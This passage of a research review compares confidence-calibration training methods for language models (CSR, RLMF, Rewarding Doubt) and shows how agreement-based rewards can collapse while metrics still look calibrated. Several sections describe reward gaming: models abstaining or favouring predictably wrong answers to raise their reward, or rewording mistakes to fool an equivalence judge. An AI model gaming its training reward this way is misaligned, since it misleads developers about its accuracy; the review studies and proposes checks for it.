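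These figures come from the November revision and differ considerably from those in the first version. The revision samples sixteen rollouts per test question instead of eight, and it assigns unreadable stated confidences a value of 0 instead of counting them as certainty in a wrong answer. From the first version to the revision, average ECE rose in some cases and fell in others for the methods that use stated confidence. With derived confidence, it rose on all three models, even before any training, so changes in training can't fully explain the differences.

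| Model | Untrained, first version | Untrained, revision | CSR, first version | CSR, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.107 | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.095 | 0.259 | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.085 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The extra rollouts are unlikely to have caused the rise. They tend to uncover more meanings, which lowers derived confidence and should bring it closer to accuracy in an overconfident model. A judge that now merges more answers would explain the rise better. The first version describes a judge that checks whether each answer entails the other, while the revision describes one that decides whether two responses convey the same meaning.

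CSR leads in both versions, but the results for correctness training differ. In the first version, correctness training lowered average ECE on all three models, though by very little on Qwen. In the revision, it raised ECE on Llama and Mistral. The choice of measurement therefore has a larger effect than differences of a few hundredths between methods.

The change in agreement after CSR training is evidently not specific to GPT-4.1 nano, which judges agreement in both training and testing. When Yu and colleagues recomputed confidence with four other estimators, three of which measure agreement by word overlap, CSR did better than both the untrained and correctness-trained models in 87 of 96 comparisons. However, GPT-4.1 nano still decided which answers were correct.

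In another experiment, a word-overlap rule replaced the language-model judge throughout. CSR's average ECE hardly changed, but its average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. Because the same rule was used in both training and testing, this experiment can't show whether the model learned to reword its mistakes. Training with the overlap rule and testing with the language-model judge would show this.

### What CSR costs in accuracy

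Averaged over the three models, correctness training raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 32.1 per cent of its starting value, and CSR raised it by 22.7 per cent, about 70 per cent as much. On the other three datasets, correctness training raised accuracy by 0.3 per cent and CSR lowered it by 1.1 per cent.

The average hides differences between models. Llama kept about two thirds of its accuracy gain. Qwen gained little even from correctness training, which raised its accuracy from about 0.24 to 0.26, and with CSR its accuracy stayed near 0.24. CSR was therefore almost purely a calibration method for Qwen.

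Yu and colleagues report no error bars because repeating every run would take too much compute. A CSR run takes between 9 and 32 hours on one A100 graphics processor. With 1,000 test questions, the sampling error in an accuracy of 0.27 is at most about 0.014, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.31 on Llama is probably not due to the choice of questions. It is unknown how much the gap would vary between training runs.

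### How much the weight matters

The first version of the paper compares a constant λ with one that rises linearly and one that rises along an S-shaped curve. All three schedules did much better than the untrained model and almost equally well, with the linear schedule slightly ahead at the end. Yu and colleagues conclude that CSR is insensitive to the schedule. But the comparison is a weak test of λ itself, because the two rising schedules cover the same range and pass its midpoint at the same time.

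At checkpoints of the Qwen run, which used the S-shaped schedule, ECE on HotpotQA fell from about 0.29 after 1,000 questions to about 0.13 after 4,000. Over the remaining 6,000 questions, ECE fell by only about 0.01 more and AUROC rose by less than 0.01. λ passes 1 after 5,000 questions, so most of the improvement came while every correct answer was still guaranteed to outrank every wrong one. This suggests that keeping λ below 1, which preserves that guarantee, would worsen calibration only slightly, although this is a single run and the learning rate also changed during training.

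The Qwen3-14B results are direct evidence that the level matters. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, the calibration reward lowered ECE further but also lowered accuracy, so Yu and colleagues used a range of 0.5 to 0.7 instead. They do not report how much accuracy fell. They trained Qwen3-32B with the usual range. In the table, ECE and AUROC are averages over the four datasets.

| Model and training | λ | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC |
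|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, none | – | 0.240 | 0.273 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-14B, correctness only | – | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-14B, CSR | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.272 | 0.149 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-32B, none | – | 0.239 | 0.196 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B, correctness only | – | 0.312 | 0.187 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-32B, CSR | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.298 | 0.130 | 0.831 |

On HotpotQA, CSR kept 63 per cent of the accuracy gain on Qwen3-14B despite the smaller weight, and 81 per cent on Qwen3-32B with the larger weight. The λ condition derived earlier doesn't explain this, because the two models started with almost the same accuracy. A model whose wrong answers repeat can tolerate a larger λ, but that would seem to favour the 14B model, which was more overconfident before training. The difference could be due to chance, since each setting was run only once. Anyone applying CSR to a new model would therefore have to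 monitor accuracy and adjust λ, as Yu and colleagues did.

### When the model is usually right

In all the runs so far, the models got most of the training questions wrong. Yu and colleagues made the task easier by putting the HotpotQA passages into the prompt, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. Adding the passages raised the untrained model's accuracy to 0.67 and lowered its ECE from 0.305 to 0.075, so there was much less to correct.

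| Training, with passages | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.075 | 0.759 |
| Correctness only | 0.777 | 0.071 | 0.767 |
| CSR | 0.769 | 0.059 | 0.781 |

CSR's advantage over correctness training on both calibration measures and its disadvantage in accuracy all shrank to about 0.01. The pattern was similar on two other datasets of multi-step questions. On MuSiQue, CSR had slightly better calibration than correctness training, but its accuracy was three points lower. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was slightly better on all three measures.

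Nobody has trained on the calibration reward alone in this setting, so the theory's predictions for high accuracy remain untested. Such a run would be useful because the predictions disagree. Yu and colleagues expect the model to repeat one answer and its accuracy to stagnate, but the ranking of rollouts in mixed groups implies that accuracy should fall, though slowly, even from a high starting point. A starting accuracy of 0.67 or more would leave plenty of room to distinguish stagnation from a fall.

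### Learning to say "I don't know"

The choice of reward also changed how often the models declined to answer. After training with Rewarding Doubt, Mistral abstained on 34.5 per cent of HotpotQA questions and 27.6 per cent of NQ-Open questions. Before training, it abstained in less than 1 per cent of its rollouts.

Yu and colleagues point out that this fits the logarithmic reward, under which an abstention with a confidence of 0 scores as high as any wrong answer can. A model can then score higher by giving up than by making an honest attempt, as with the hackable rewards that Tan and colleagues tested. Abstaining is not inevitable, however. Llama learned to state a confidence of 0 on 32.6 per cent of HotpotQA questions but abstained on only 6.9 per cent, so it usually still gave an answer.

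CSR had the opposite effect, making abstention rarer. The untrained Llama model abstained in 12.6 per cent of its HotpotQA rollouts. Correctness training reduced this to 5.3 per cent and CSR to 0.1 per cent. Yu and colleagues explain that an abstention earns nothing from the correctness reward. But a wrong answer also earns nothing, so this can't be why CSR reduced abstention more than correctness training did.

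The calibration reward is a better explanation, because abstentions agree with one another. Suppose four of eight rollouts say "I don't know" and the other four each give a different wrong name. Each abstention agrees with three of the other seven rollouts and gets a calibration reward of 4/7, while each wrong name gets 1. GRPO therefore reinforces the wrong names. CSR treats a shared admission of ignorance like a shared mistake, and the user can recognise the model's uncertainty only by sampling several answers.

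### RLMF keeps the accuracy reward but gives it little weight

RLMF includes an accuracy reward but gives it only a twelfth of the weight of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works, and tested them on ten datasets. They measured faithfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 means that stated confidence fully matches the measured consistency of the answers. The Brier loss in the table compares that consistency, not the stated confidence, with correctness, so it measures how well agreement predicts whether an answer is right.

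| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama, same rewards without RLMF's advantage scaling | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama, RLMF | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, none | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3, same rewards without RLMF's advantage scaling | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, RLMF | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues report that each of their five rewards was critical in an ablation. The main runs used all five and preserved or improved accuracy. But greater faithfulness didn't always make agreement a better guide to correctness. On Llama, the advantage scaling raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 while the Brier loss rose from 0.20 to 0.26. A model with an accuracy of 0.41 could get a lower loss, 0.24, with a confidence of 0.41 on every question.

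A comparison of training questions shows that accuracy can fall even when training includes an accuracy reward. In the main runs, half the questions were the ones where the model rated its own faithfulness highest, and half were the ones where its rating was lowest. Liu and colleagues also trained on a random selection and on questions that the model handled badly.

| Questions used to train Qwen3-8B | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier loss |
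|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest self-ratings | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Handled badly | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With random questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.23, yet its Brier loss was the lowest of all. A constant confidence of 0.23 would produce the same loss, so the low value does not show an improvement. The model was wrong more often, which made its correctness easier to predict.

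This looks like the degenerate behaviour described by the theory, and the reward weights make it plausible. A stated confidence that misses the measured consistency by 0.29 reduces the faithfulness reward by as much as a correct answer adds to the accuracy reward. A model could therefore increase its total reward by preferring answers whose consistency it can predict, even if they are wrong.

The loss of accuracy could have other explanations. Liu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by faithfulness alone, so they could have chosen one that had lost accuracy. They also used a single random seed, and Llama's accuracy was 0.41 with all three sets of questions. To attribute the loss to the reward, one would have to repeat the run on random questions with a larger accuracy weight.

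### A failure caused by the targets

Confidence training can also fail without any reward to exploit. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, from April 2026, describes an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, with a preregistered plan and stopping rule. The experiment tried to teach the model to state, in a single answer, a confidence that matched its consistency across ten samples.

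The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the target confidence, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for all ten. The targets therefore measure accuracy rather than agreement between answers, despite the title. Ordinary supervised training then taught the model to write its most common answer followed by the target.

The model was right all ten times on 963 questions and wrong all ten times on 729, leaving only 308 with mixed results. The registered plan also limited training to questions on which the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, 87 per cent of which had a target of 95 per cent.

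After training, the model reported near-maximum confidence on 98.4 per cent of test questions, up from 97.7 per cent before. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent. These results met the registered rule for stopping.

In an unplanned follow-up, the author removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. Most targets were still extreme, but they now lay at both ends of the scale.

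| TriviaQA test questions | Accuracy, per cent | AUROC | Near-maximum confidence, per cent of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2 | 0.554 | 97.7 |
| With the filter | 49.6 | 0.509 | 98.4 |
| Without the filter | 49.7 | 0.774 | 49.8 |

A control trained on the same questions and answers but with shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The model trained on the real targets almost always reported a confidence of either 5 or 95 per cent. It was right on 22.3 per cent of the 494 questions where it reported 5 per cent, and on 77.1 per cent of the 498 where it reported 95 per cent. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, so the model separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its confidence was far too extreme in both directions.

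In the failed run, the model learned to give a constant confidence because nearly every training example had a confidence of 95 per cent. A model might also do this to exploit a calibration reward, but here the author recorded the answers and targets before training, so the model could not make a target easier to match by changing its answers. Changing the examples, with the same model and training objective, was enough to restore the missing information.

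Accuracy fell by almost the same amount with and without the filter, even though only the unfiltered set contained wrong answers, and it fell without any reward. A drop in accuracy after confidence training therefore does not by itself show that a model has exploited its reward. CSR's ablation provides stronger evidence because correctness training on the same questions raised accuracy.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test not used in training, the unfiltered model's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 77.4 per cent. The shuffled control scored 56.1 per cent, but the author's program could read an answer in only 66 of its 498 responses. The trained model also wrote its answers in a new format, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better answers. The study used one model and one seed, and its author calls for a larger replication, where fewer questions might fall at the extremes.

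## How well agreement tracks correctness, and how collapse appears in the metrics

Agreement-based rewards rely on a model's answers agreeing more when they are right. Several studies have tested this on models not trained to agree. In these models, agreement carries information about correctness, but many errors are unanimous.

### Confident errors

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, July 2026) audited 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The 53 participants in a graduate course had collected the answers, each writing their own prompts and asking every assigned question 50 times. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

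The audit measures agreement as the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. The table gives the rank correlation between this majority share and whether the most common answer was right.

| Model | GPQA: majority share | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: correlation | AIME: majority share | AIME: accuracy | AIME: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
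| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

All the correlations are positive, but they are lowest for the largest model. In 77 per cent of GPQA cases, at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. Unanimous answers were only slightly more accurate. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found that all 50 GPT-4.1 answers agreed in about half of the GPQA groups. Those unanimous answers were right 59 per cent of the time.

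Different models also share confident errors. Kaihua Ding asked three Claude models 48 of the GPQA questions, ten times each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, while their general preferences for certain letters would predict about five matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 14 shared errors. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, since all four models answered D to one question whose listed answer is B. But if the errors are real, rewarding one model for matching another's majority answer would reinforce them.

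Newer models show the same pattern on easier questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, measuring consistency across altered versions of each question instead of repeated samples. About 90 per cent of all answers had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate was 5.8 per cent among these answers and 34 per cent among the rest. Low consistency was therefore a good warning sign, but it missed the 60 per cent of the 2,014 wrong answers that scored at least 0.8.

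### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) report more favourable results in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets of mathematics and factual questions, scoring each answer by how many of 100 further samples agreed with it. Averaged over the combinations, this agreement rate had an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.836. The models' stated confidence did much worse, with an ECE of 0.268 and an AUROC of 0.635.

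In October 2026, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the opposite for ECE. They compared three signals on 842 questions answered by Qwen2.5 models: stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They then split the Brier loss into three parts:

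Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, and it is the same for every signal.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss |
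|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the highest ECE but the lowest Brier loss, because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy of 0.28, but it rarely separated right answers from wrong ones.

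The two studies reach different conclusions about ECE mainly because Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated every signal for each combination of model and task, while Zollo and colleagues used the stated numbers unchanged. Recalibration can turn a habitual "95 per cent" into the model's average accuracy, but it can't add information the number lacked. Both studies found that repeated sampling discriminates better between correct and incorrect answers than asking the model for its confidence.

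### Does difficulty explain the differences?

Kaihua Ding calls the link between agreement and correctness weak, while Zollo and colleagues call agreement a strong signal. They differ partly because they use different statistics. If no two questions have the same agreement score, even ranking every correct answer above every wrong one gives a rank correlation of at most 0.87. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report AUROC values between 0.61 and 0.85 for agreement, so the best results in the audit are about as good as the average Zollo and colleagues found.

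Task difficulty explains some of the remaining gap. The next table averages the results of Zollo and colleagues over five Qwen3 models. The table's calibration error is a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error of agreement | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.91 | 0.037 | 0.80 |
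| PolyMath (multilingual mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.064 | 0.90 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.61 | 0.168 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.49 | 0.123 | 0.89 |
| WebQuestions (web queries) | 0.38 | 0.204 | 0.72 |

Calibration is generally worse on the harder datasets, but TriviaQA is harder than SciQ and has better results on both measures. Across models, the relationship reverses. Qwen3-0.6B was the least accurate of the five, at 46 per cent, and its agreement was the best calibrated. In Kaihua Ding's audit, AIME was harder than GPQA for every model, yet agreement tracked correctness better on AIME.

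A better explanation is how often a model's wrong answers coincide. A model that doesn't know an AIME answer can scatter its guesses over hundreds of numbers, but on GPQA it has only three wrong options. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a model's stable preference for particular wrong answers. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from its other groups of answers and simulated independent draws. The simulations reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 per cent on AIME. The participants' different prompts may account for the rest. AIME is both harder and more open-ended than GPQA, so these data can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of answer format.

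Difficulty matters most for majority voting, because voting discards correct answers that appear only occasionally. On GPQA questions where about 13 per cent of GPT-4.1 nano's answers were right, voting lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most problems in a hard science benchmark and that agreement couldn't be used to tell when voting was safe.

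### When agreement becomes the reward

These studies measure models whose training had not rewarded agreement between answers. Zollo and colleagues rely on this in their method, which learns to predict agreement from pairs of answers. They sample two answers to each of several hundred questions and record only whether the two match. A single comparison gives little information about a question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates their agreement probability. A small calibrator fitted to these comparisons can then assign a confidence to a single new answer.

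Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibrator's error in predicting agreement goes to zero as the number of questions grows. Its error in predicting correctness is at most that error plus the average gap between agreement and correctness. The language model stays frozen, so fitting the calibrator can't change this gap, but training the model on an agreement reward can.

Suppose a model has a favourite answer to each of 100 questions. On 50 of them it gives the favourite 90 per cent of the time, and 45 of those favourites are right. On the other 50 it gives the favourite 60 per cent of the time, and 30 are right. If the majority share serves as confidence in the favourite, the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 0.70. Majority-vote training then makes the model give its favourite every time. The favourites are unchanged, so 75 are still right, but confidence is now 1 on every question. The ECE has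 risen to 0.25 and the AUROC has fallen to 0.5, which an audit of the original model would not have predicted.

Training can also improve how well agreement tracks correctness, as it did when CSR combined its calibration reward with a correctness reward. A good result before training is therefore weak evidence of how well agreement will track correctness afterwards, and developers have to measure it again on the trained model.

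### How collapse can look like calibration

When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on CSR's calibration reward alone, accuracy fell to about 0.03 while AUROC stayed high. A constructed example shows how a model with such low accuracy can still have a low ECE. Suppose the model answers each question 16 times and all 16 answers differ. The derived confidence is then 1/16, or 0.0625, on every question. If 3 per cent of the answers happen to be right, the ECE is only 0.0625 − 0.03, or about 0.03. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.295 before any training.

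The Brier loss is also misleading. In this example it is 0.030, about a fifth of the best value that Ghosh and colleagues measured, but nearly all of it comes from the uncertainty term, and the resolution is zero.

AUROC depends on how the few correct answers are distributed across questions. If all 16 answers to each question differ, AUROC is undefined, because a question counts as correct only when at least half its rollouts are correct. If the model instead always answers 30 questions correctly and gives scattered, wrong answers to the other 970, accuracy is still 0.03 but AUROC is 1. A high AUROC is almost guaranteed when the remaining questions are scattered like this. With a consistent judge, any question that counts as correct has at least eight matching rollouts and therefore a derived confidence of at least 0.18, compared with 0.0625 for a scattered question.

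The opposite collapse, in which the model repeats one wrong answer, gives a derived confidence of 1. If the model does this on 97 per cent of questions and always answers the rest correctly, its ECE is 0.97.

One summary measure, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), reveals both collapses. It is the share of all questions on which a user who accepts only the most confident answers would accept a wrong one, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. Lower is better, and 0.5 is the worst possible value.

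| Behaviour on 1,000 questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 answers differ on every question | 0.03 | 0.03 | Undefined | 0.50 |
| 30 questions always right, answers to the rest scattered | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| One repeated answer per question, right on 30 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Yu and colleagues measured an AUGRC of 0.38 for Llama on HotpotQA before training and 0.28 after training with the full CSR reward. Scattering shows up in AUGRC because a user who accepts most of the answers still gets wrong ones, even if the confidence scores rank the answers well.

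Repetition is easy to see in the ECE only when the correct answers are known and the model is often wrong. On a test where 95 per cent of the repeated answers are right, the ECE is only 0.05. Without reference answers, repetition cannot be detected from the scores, because it can receive the maximum score for both majority voting and RLMF's faithfulness.

### Measurements that reveal each collapse

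No single measurement distinguishes all the ways a policy can degenerate, but a few simple ones together do.

| Measurement | Answers scattered on each question | One answer repeated per question | Same answer to every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls towards 0 | May not change | Falls to the share of questions with that answer |
| Derived confidence with K rollouts | Piles up at 1/K | Piles up at 1 | Piles up at 1 |
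| Distinct answers per question | Close to K | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct majority answers across questions | Many | Many | 1 |

Evaluations should report accuracy first, on the same questions as the calibration measures. A histogram of confidence is more useful than the average, since a model that gives scattered answers to half the questions and the same answer every time to the others can have an unremarkable average. On multiple-choice tests, evaluations that count answers across questions should also shuffle the options. When Kaihua Ding did this with GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions, the majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35 per cent of them, so some of the agreement was evidently on the letter rather than the content.

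Changing the number of rollouts is another way to check for collapse. If a model divides its answers evenly among four meanings, its derived confidence stays near 0.25 with either 16 or 32 rollouts. If every answer has a new meaning, the confidence halves from 0.0625 to 0.031. At an accuracy of 0.03, the extra rollouts would lower the ECE to about 0.001, making the collapsed model look almost perfectly calibrated.

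Confidence estimators not used in training can show whether a model has learned to exploit the equivalence judge. If the model has only learned to reword its mistakes, confidence will be higher with a better judge. But if the wrong answers differ in meaning, every agreement-based estimator will give low confidence, so these estimators cannot replace measuring accuracy.

A probe doesn't depend on how the sampled answers compare, but it needs to be compared with a classifier that sees only the words of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 factual settings, the probe did no better than such a classifier at the layer where the probe first became informative.

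When questions have no reference answers, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend first checking the model on a small labelled sample. They propose reporting the error rate among high-agreement answers, the share of all errors that fall among those answers, and the share of those high-agreement errors in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In their finance tests, these figures were 5.8, 60 and 78 per cent. A policy that has collapsed into repetition would score 100 per cent on the last two, while a policy whose answers are fully scattered would have no high-agreement answers to check.
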